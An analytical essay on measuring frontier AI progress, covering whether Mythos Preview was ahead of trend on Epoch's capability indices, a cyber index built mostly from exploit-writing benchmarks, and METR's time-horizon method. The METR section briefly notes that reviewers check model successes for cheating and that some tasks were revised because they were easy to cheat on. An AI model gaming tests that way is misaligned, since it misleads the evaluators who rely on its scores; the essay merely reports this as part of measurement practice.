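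The index's formula probably explains this. A benchmark has little influence on a model's fitted capability if the model already scores near the top of the curve. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability adds about four percentage points to a score of 93.9%, but about 13 to a score of 77.8%, which is what Mythos Preview got on SWE-bench Pro. The capability estimate can therefore be off by several units without a large error on a score near the top, whereas a strong result lower on the curve raises the estimate substantially.

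The author checked how much each benchmark mattered by leaving them out one at a time. SWE-bench Pro made the largest difference. Without it, the second estimate falls by 0.9 points, to 160.6, and the lead shrinks from two months to about 1.2 months, so this one coding benchmark accounts for around two fifths of the lead. The score on that benchmark is also slightly uncertain, because a chart elsewhere in Anthropic's system card implies 84.8% instead of 77.8%.

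Another weakness of the second estimate, which the essay acknowledges, is that only Mythos Preview was scored with the revised benchmarks, while every other model kept its score from the original set. If the new tests would also have raised the scores of OpenAI's recent models, the trend line should be higher and the lead smaller.

### How much of the jump was catching up

The three estimates and their leads imply that the industry's trend line was at about 159.2 points on 7 April. The line rises 14 points a year, so it was at about 156.8 when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Opus 4.6 scored about 155, which put it nearly two points, or a month and a half, behind the trend.

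Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best score on the public index rose by 5.4 to 6.5 points, depending on the estimate, while the industry trend line rose by 2.3. Anthropic therefore gained three to four points more than the trend. Nearly two of those points closed its earlier deficit, and the rest put it ahead of the trend. The calculation is rough and the scores are uncertain, but it suggests that catching up accounts for about half of the jump on the public index.

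A deficit of a month and a half is too small to reduce a five-month lead to one or two months, so the rest of the difference must come from the change of index. Mythos Preview was about eight points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, but only 5.4 to 6.5 points above on the public one. Either a point represents a smaller gain in capability on Anthropic's index, or Mythos Preview improved less on the public tests than on Anthropic's.

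There is some support for each possibility. Todd had heard that Anthropic set its scale incorrectly, by giving 130 points to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, this would stretch the scale, because the later Sonnet was closer to GPT-5 in ability and the same 20 points would cover a smaller real difference. Models above GPT-5 would then score too high. Todd thought Naam's conversion had not fully corrected for this and that an estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview was slightly too high. The problem should affect the third estimate in *How good is Mythos?* less, because that estimate uses a fitted line, which corrects for a scale that is stretched evenly.

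Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. If he is right, part of the disagreement is about which skills to count. The catching-up argument would then depend partly on a different claim, that Mythos Preview's gains were concentrated in a few skills.

### Objections to the conversion

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful. Other critics had more specific complaints. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Naam used a Claude Opus model to do the conversion and that his chart gives Claude 3 Opus a score that doesn't match the public one. Most of the other points did match. An error in one old model's score would not change Mythos Preview's placement much unless the conversion depended heavily on that model, but it is a reason to check the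 calculation.

A larger difficulty is that little connects the two indices. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's summary of the system card, notes that Anthropic's internal scores overlap only sparsely with external ones. Anthropic's internal tests can rank Claude models in detail, but other companies' models have not taken them. Comparisons between companies therefore depend on the few tests that both sides share, and errors in those tests affect the whole comparison.

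The conversion is also an extrapolation. Mythos Preview's AECI score was several points higher than any earlier Claude model's, so it fell outside the range where anyone could check how the two indices correspond. If the relationship changes at higher scores, perhaps because the public index gives more weight to mathematics there, a straight-line conversion will be wrong.

Naam's chart and Anthropic's also use the same data from Anthropic, as a commenter on Todd's essay pointed out, so they are not two separate measurements. Naam changed the units and added other companies' models for comparison, but he had no new evidence about Mythos Preview. Any bias in Anthropic's choice of tests therefore remains in his chart.

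These objections weaken Naam's chart and the third estimate, but not the first estimate, which doesn't use Anthropic's index and gives the smallest lead. The catching-up view would therefore still have support even if the conversion were useless, though that support would depend on a limited set of published benchmarks.

### Announcement dates and release dates

The three estimates also depend on dating Mythos Preview by its announcement and other models by their general release. As *How good is Mythos?* notes, companies often give selected customers a model weeks before its general release. Mythos Preview is therefore dated at an earlier stage of release than the other models.

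The essay cites OpenAI's o3 as an earlier example of a company showing outstanding results months before general release. Epoch AI dates o3 to 16 April 2025 and scores it at 147.06. Dating the same model three months earlier would have put it another 3.5 points above the line, a larger lead than any of the three estimates gives Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview would have been exactly on trend with a general release in early May by the first estimate, or in early June by the second. The essay appeared four weeks after the announcement, when the model was still unavailable to the public, so by the first estimate its lead over the trend had almost gone. OpenAI must already have had a nearly finished version of GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its announcement, because it released the model 16 days later. Part of Anthropic's apparent lead may come from disclosing its results at an earlier stage.

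General release is not an ideal date either, because withholding a model doesn't slow the underlying progress. It is the right date for measuring what the public can use. To measure how fast the laboratories are advancing, it would be better to date every model by when it first worked inside the company, but companies rarely publish those dates. With inconsistent dates, a lead of one or two months is too small to establish that the industry sped up.

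### Which trend matters

Mowshowitz guessed that Naam's conversion was meaningful, but he also saw a reason to keep comparing Claude models with each other. He thought earlier Claude models had scored low on the ECI because of particular weaknesses that Mythos Preview would share. If Mythos Preview no longer underperformed despite those weaknesses, he argued, something had changed, and people should expect more of future Claude models.

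This objection is strong if the old deficit came from the mix of tests. A company whose models are weak at images, for example, may score below its rivals for years without being behind them in other skills. To catch up on the index, it would then need unusually large gains in those other skills. But if Anthropic scored lower because it was late to adopt methods its rivals already used, it might have caught up just by adopting them. The public scores don't show which of these happened.

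A similar problem affects later evidence of acceleration. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index. But METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration, as it does for the laggard in the invented example.

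Todd accepted that Mythos Preview was about on trend on the public index, and that on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three if general release took another month. He considered four explanations for the faster progress. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic "may have simply caught up". Second, Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an amount it could not repeat. Third, AI might be learning general skills that make long tasks progressively easier. Fourth, AI might be speeding up Anthropic's own research. He found the first two most plausible but ruled none of them out.

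Todd saw a comparable pattern in revenue. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total increased, which can happen even if neither company grows faster than before. Once Anthropic had caught up, its growth might continue at the old rate, which would be an acceleration for the industry, or slow to match OpenAI's. He proposed a similar test for capabilities, checking whether the next one or two major models also scored above trend on the ECI.

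Even so, he said he would watch Anthropic's index more closely than the public one. He was concerned with whether AI would start to speed up its own development, and he thought skill at long coding tasks mattered more for that than skill at mathematics. A model that had only caught up in general ability could still be an important advance for his purposes if it was well ahead in coding.

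## The case for a narrow gain in a few skills

Estimates put Mythos Preview one or two months ahead of trend in general ability and seven months ahead in cyber skills. Both can be right if its gain was narrow. A general index would then understate the gain, and a headline about hacking would make it look like a large gain in every skill.

Suppose an index is the plain average of ten tests, and scores on every test have been rising by two percentage points a month. A new model is released when the trend predicts 50% on each test. It scores 50% on nine of them and 64% on the tenth, which measures hacking. The model is seven months ahead of trend in hacking, but its average is 51.4%, which is only about three weeks ahead.

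Now suppose the hacking test is nearly saturated. The trend predicts 89%, and no model can fairly score above 90%. However skilled the model is, it can beat the trend by only one point there, which puts its average about a day and a half ahead of trend. Even on the hacking test alone, its lead will look like just two weeks.

Although the public ECI isn't a plain average, it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which documents versions of the index for particular fields. A large gain in cyber skills would therefore barely move a model's public score unless the same improvement also helped it elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their field.

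### A cyber version of the index

For its June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI built an index called the Cyber-ECI from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch first fit the item response model to general and cyber benchmarks together. It then held each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and found the capability score that best fit each AI model's results on the cyber benchmarks alone. An AI model with a Cyber-ECI of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on cyber tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

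Epoch AI scales each field-specific index to the same two fixed points as the general index. The field-specific indices therefore all rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether models are improving faster at hacking than at mathematics. They can still show a sudden departure from the trend within one field.

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap slightly, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is a clear lead over the trend.

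Although the index is labelled "cyber", most of its benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, a working attack on a known vulnerability in a program. Only one is explicitly about defence. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the simulated networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's own set of flawed financial programs.

Some of these sources are more independent than others. AISI is a government body, but Anthropic collaborated with the researchers who made ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI had no detailed results for SCONE-Bench, so it based the perfect score on a remark that Mythos Preview had exploited every vulnerability tested. But it also had to leave out the April version's successes on AISI's harder network, because AISI had not published an average score for that network.

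The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also looks different on the two new exploit benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 points for each, depending on how far the model gets. The Decoder reported that, with occasional hints from people, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, which is less than a twofold lead. But Mythos Preview reached the highest tier, meaning complete success, on 21 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many as GPT-5.5, which reached it on two.

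The gap is much smaller on ExploitGym, even though it counts only complete successes. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Mythos Preview solved 157 problems within a two-hour limit, 31% more than GPT-5.5, which solved 120. Each model used its own company's coding harness, so some of that difference may come from the software around the models. *ExploitGym* estimates that only 60–70% of the benchmark's 898 problems were solvable in the default setting. Both models solved far fewer than that, so saturation can't explain the small gap.

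### Why an earlier estimate found almost no lead

A month before Epoch AI's analysis, *How good is Mythos?* combined the cyber results then available and found almost no jump. For each benchmark with enough history, it fitted a trend to the record scores before Mythos Preview and calculated how many months ahead of the trend the model was. It repeated the calculation many times with resampled data, each time taking the median lead across benchmarks. The author called this more a sanity check than a formal meta-analysis.

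| | May estimate | June Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead over trend | 0.75 months (90th percentile: 2.6) | 7 months (90% interval: 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5's lead over trend | 1.36 months (90th percentile: 4.8) | 3 months (90% interval: 1 to 5) |
| How it combines the tests | Median of separate leads | One capability score fitted to all results |
| Version of Mythos Preview | Early checkpoint on most tests | April checkpoint |

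The two estimates for GPT-5.5 are fairly compatible, so the main disagreement is about Mythos Preview. The two checkpoints described earlier probably explain much of it. Epoch AI attributes the Microsoft result to the early checkpoint. The May essay also reported that no model had completed AISI's harder network, but the April checkpoint later completed it in three of ten attempts. The essay's AISI results must therefore also have come from the early checkpoint, which was about level with GPT-5.5.

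The CyberGym score did come from the final version, but that benchmark has the saturation problem described earlier, and the effect can be large. Mythos Preview scored 1.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on CyberGym. With a slope of 1 in the index's formula, that difference corresponds to 0.09 units of capability if the highest fair score is 100%, but 0.54 units, six times as much, if it is 85%.

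Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, could not measure any further improvement. Anthropic ran 35 of its challenges ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved every one every time. Anthropic said that no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough when it released the model. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared over the following weeks, too late for the first comparisons.

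The median also makes a narrow gain hard to see. If a model is on trend on three tests and ten months ahead on two, its median lead is zero. Using the median is reasonable when one faulty test could distort an average, but here it also discards evidence that would reveal a gain in a few skills.

The June estimate is better evidence about the model that Anthropic's partners used, because it covers that version and uses harder tests. Its estimate of a seven-month lead is still imprecise. A three-month lead would be noticeable but not extraordinary, since GPT-5.5 had about the same lead within weeks. A 13-month lead would be more than a year of progress at once.

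### How broad was the gain in exploit writing?

Even within exploit writing, a high success rate can come from a small number of problems, as in Anthropic's Firefox evaluation. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, and asked it to turn one into a working exploit. Anthropic ran five trials from each group, 250 in total, in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences. A model got full marks for running its own code and half marks for partial control.

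In Anthropic's earlier work, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did far better, but almost all of its successes used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes it started from. A model that always recognised those two bugs but could exploit no others could still succeed in nearly every trial. The 250 trials are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit these bugs reliably, but much weaker evidence that it can exploit a wide range of bugs.

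Anthropic then removed the two bugs and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models, so its lead did not depend only on those bugs. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and only unreliably. The improvement is real but less dramatic than the difference in success rates.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of Anthropic's models, did better after Anthropic removed the two easiest targets. Anthropic guessed from a few transcripts that Sonnet had recognised the best bugs but could not finish exploiting them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those were gone. A score on this test therefore depends on both which target a model chooses and how well it writes exploits.

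The original success rate is informative about risk because choosing a good target is a useful skill and an attacker may need only one working exploit. The number of different bugs is the better measure of whether Mythos Preview improved across many kinds of exploit, and that number is small for every model.

### Finding vulnerabilities

The evidence is weaker for a jump in finding vulnerabilities, the other skill in which Anthropic claimed one. Epoch AI had to rely mostly on indirect evidence because there was no public benchmark on which the best models could still improve. The closest substitute was an internal Anthropic test in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and then try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model. This is a solid advantage, but the test measures finding and exploiting flaws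 together.

Outside the laboratory, reports of vulnerabilities rose sharply. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI later counted around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of roughly 490 before the Mythos announcement.

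The number of vulnerabilities found depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are. Companies could have produced the rise in May by putting in 3.6 times as much effort with tools no better than before. Spending did increase. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, the programme through which its partners used Mythos Preview. OpenAI started a similar effort, so companies were using its models too, which makes it even harder to attribute the later counts to one model.

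Mozilla provides a closer comparison because it used successive Claude models on the same browser. According to The Decoder, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had caught in Firefox 148. Several other partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast. These reports suggest a large practical gain, but they don't control for effort, and Anthropic gave the partners free credits.

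Evidence also suggests that earlier models were already good at this work. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. This weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found them, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program without guidance.

Mythos Preview's results were less impressive for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, than for Mozilla. It found one low-severity vulnerability in curl's code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that previous AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found.

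But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs. If few discoverable flaws remained, an excellent bug finder and a good one would both find almost nothing. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview can't find serious flaws in every program, but it doesn't show how much better the model is than its predecessors. A fair test would give several models the same budget and the same unfamiliar code, with known flaws still in it.

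Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Skill at writing exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and confirmed 90.8% of those they reviewed. That is a high rate, but the other 21,119 had no outside review. There is also no comparable rate for earlier models, so the figure doesn't show an improvement.

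A model's ability to filter its own findings matters in practice even if discovery improved only moderately. Finding candidates is of limited use if experts must spend weeks checking them. Filtering saves the experts time, which lets companies search much more code.

### Claude's strengths outside cybersecurity

Claude models' abilities were uneven well before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the models' general scores with their scores on separate indices of software engineering and mathematics benchmarks. In most generations, Claude models scored above their general level in software engineering, and they tended to score below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within a point of their general scores.

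A company whose models are always strong at code could improve equally in every skill and keep the same imbalance, so an old imbalance doesn't prove that the new gain was narrow. We would need to see the imbalance grow with Mythos Preview, and the available results are only suggestive. *How good is Mythos?* placed the model about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro but on trend on OSWorld, which tests computer use. The model set no record on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of command-line tasks, it scored 82%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.5.

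This pattern fits a large gain in exploit writing, a smaller one in programming, and roughly ordinary progress elsewhere. But Mythos Preview also improved on all six of Anthropic's AI research tasks. Most of those tasks involve writing and speeding up programs, so they could belong to the same group of skills. That group would then cover much of what programmers and AI researchers do, and the gain would be narrow only relative to a model's full range of abilities.

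A broad improvement can also look narrow if some tests are especially sensitive to it. Suppose an attack requires ten steps in a row, and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one. It will complete the whole attack about 11% of the time. If general improvements raise its chance on each step to 90%, an increase of an eighth, it will complete the whole attack about 35% of the time, more than three times as often as before.

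The Cyber-ECI partly corrects for this by assigning a large slope to benchmarks on which scores climb steeply, so a big increase in score counts as a smaller increase in capability. The correction depends on having enough models in the steep part of the curve, which is hard for new tests that most earlier models fail.

The estimates are also uncertain enough that the gain may not be narrow. The cyber interval starts at three months, and the general estimates allow a lead of up to about four and a half, so a uniform lead of around four months is possible. That would require the cyber estimate to be too high and the general estimates too low.

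### One general ability or several?

A narrow gain is less plausible if AI skills normally improve together. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If one quantity explains nearly all the variation in scores, a model far ahead in one skill should usually be ahead in the rest.

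Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models identically. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

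Part of this agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Nearly every test will rank a 2026 model above a 2023 model, even if the skills it measures have little to do with those in other tests. Similarly, height and reading ability rise together among children aged five to fifteen because older children are taller and read better, but height is a poor guide to reading ability among ten-year-olds.

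Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. He used a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid professional work, and 96 model configurations with results on all twelve. A standard statistical test supported keeping only one factor. When he extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared and was closely associated with release date. After he adjusted every score for release date, its share fell to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

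Zhu then hid the scores on each professional benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a prediction based on three factors explained 81%. The three factors therefore added some information to the average, though the advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods that fitted the data less well. His results support a strong general ability with smaller differences between skills, so a gain in only a few skills is possible but would probably be unusual.

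The number of factors also depends on the models and methods researchers choose. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three factors: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Zhu cites another study that found eight.

The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A weaker general factor would make narrow gains more likely today than a few years ago. But the later figure is based on just four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

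Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* has the most relevant evidence about Anthropic's models. It found a general component that captured about half the variation in the data, and a second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at tasks that require acting over many steps, but weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models.

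The essay describes two possible reasons that scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at very different tasks, so a company that improves it gets gains on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill requires separate work, and scores rise together because companies invest in all the skills at once. A narrow jump is easy to explain in a contingent world, where a company could put more work into one skill. Epoch AI considered the Claude pattern slight evidence for a contingent world.

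The essay suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill, to see whether its results still follow general capability. Exploit writing would be a reasonable candidate, but Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no dedicated cyber test, and the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview has a Cyber-ECI but no general score to compare it with.

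## How a time horizon is measured

The ECI's units are arbitrary, but METR's time horizons are in minutes and hours of human work, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes as a common currency for comparing very different tasks. A two-hour horizon means that a model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure can be misread as the time a model can work before it stops or goes wrong. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its latest values.

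### From tasks to human times

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours each.

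*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and gave example tasks. A person needs about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. Making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours. Software scores every answer.

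To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience and times them. It pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing quickly. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours.

METR relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks in its suite that have no usable measured time, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians. The share is much higher among long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

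Even the measured times are imprecise. In March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempt times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

Human times also depend on how well people know the material. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI models' success rates on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore compares a model's horizon to the work of a new hire or a freelancer rather than that of an experienced employee.

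### Fitting the curve

METR typically runs each model about eight times on each task. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail, after reviewers have checked suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The formula closely resembles the one behind the ECI, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on human time.

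METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. Similar tasks provide overlapping evidence, so METR divides the weight of each task by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR calculates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws a random set of task families from the suite, with repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. For GPT-5, the January estimate was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480.

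These intervals make comparisons between models look more uncertain than they are. If the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for better results. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could be steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

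A mistake in METR's analysis had a similar effect. Until March 2026, a penalty on large values of β made every curve slightly too shallow. When METR corrected the mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

### Horizons at other success rates

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p. Solving the formula for t gives:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

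For an 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope on its software tasks of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is about 0.87 in the formula above. The 80% horizon is then 0.25^(1/0.87), or about a fifth, of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours should have an 80% horizon of about one hour. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

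But models with the same 50% horizon can have different slopes. The table shows three invented models that all have a 50% horizon of five hours.

| Slope β | 80% horizon | Success rate on 20-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 minutes | 33% |
| 1 | 75 minutes | 20% |
| 2 | 150 minutes | 6% |

The model with the steepest curve is the most reliable on short tasks and the least likely to complete very long ones. Which model is more useful depends on the job. A one-in-three chance of completing a 20-hour task may be valuable if someone can easily check the result and run the task again, but the 80% horizon is more informative when mistakes have serious consequences.

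Opus 4.6 has an unusually shallow curve. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, but METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. Some of this difference may be noise. METR compared several ways of fitting the curve by hiding a family of tasks and predicting the results on it, and the predictions were best when all models shared the same slope. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. The data are apparently still too sparse to measure each model's slope well, so a difference between two models' 80% horizons is weak evidence unless it is large.

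A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, and trying a failed task again often won't help.

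A model can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 completed several tasks of more than four hours when its horizon was 110 minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first describes the horizon, incorrectly, as the longest task a model can complete, then gives the correct definition.

### Doubling times and the change of tasks

To measure the pace of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the horizon on that line takes to double. If it rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

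A model whose horizon is twice as long as the trend predicts is one doubling time ahead. That lead is about six months using METR's published doubling time for the whole period since 2019 (196 days), but only about three months using the one for models since 2024 (89 days).

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current one. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It also moved to different testing software, which had a relatively small effect. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

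| Model | 50% horizon, old suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose, which made progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times on the new one, so the measured gap more than doubled even though the models had not changed.

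The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR suspected that the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, but thought the better suite was worth a slight change in what it measures. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and kept their old values.

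Measured time horizons also depend on how people estimate human time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easiest problems. This would shorten the horizons of weaker models, which mostly solve easy problems, and so make the trend steeper.

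### What equal steps on the scale mean

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. If so, moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks requires as much extra ability as moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 models.

They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which could bend but never go down:

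ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The left side is the log-odds, which expresses the probability of success p on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The model's ability is α, and f is the spline, which converts human time to difficulty for AI in the same way for all models.

A fuller version of their analysis lets individual tasks and task families be harder or easier than their human time suggests. It also accounts for the similarity between one model's repeated attempts at the same task. If those attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

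The spline was almost flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

Part of the reason may be how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of their contractors and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, many spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If a task takes ten minutes mainly because its instructions are long, the time people take is a poor measure of its difficulty.

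Where difficulty rises slowly with task length, a small gain in ability can produce a large gain in time horizon. With METR's average slope, a model whose horizon is ten times as long as another's should succeed about 88% of the time on tasks that the weaker model passes 50% of the time. But if difficulty rose only a tenth as fast between three and 30 minutes, a model with a 30-minute horizon would be only slightly better than one with a three-minute horizon, succeeding on three-minute tasks about 55% of the time instead of 50%.

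To check whether the spline was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions with four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks, for twelve scores in all. Both versions of their analysis did better than the straight line on all twelve.

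Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the straight line and the splines gave nearly the same curves. The flat stretch therefore matters more for the history of the trend than for comparisons between 2026 models, whose horizons are hours long. But it shows that the relationship between human time and difficulty can change along the scale. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond that.

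Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without using the spline to convert them back into human time. After they stretched and shifted these abilities to fit METR's scale, the result was almost identical to METR's published curve, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The time horizons they calculated with the spline matched it less closely.

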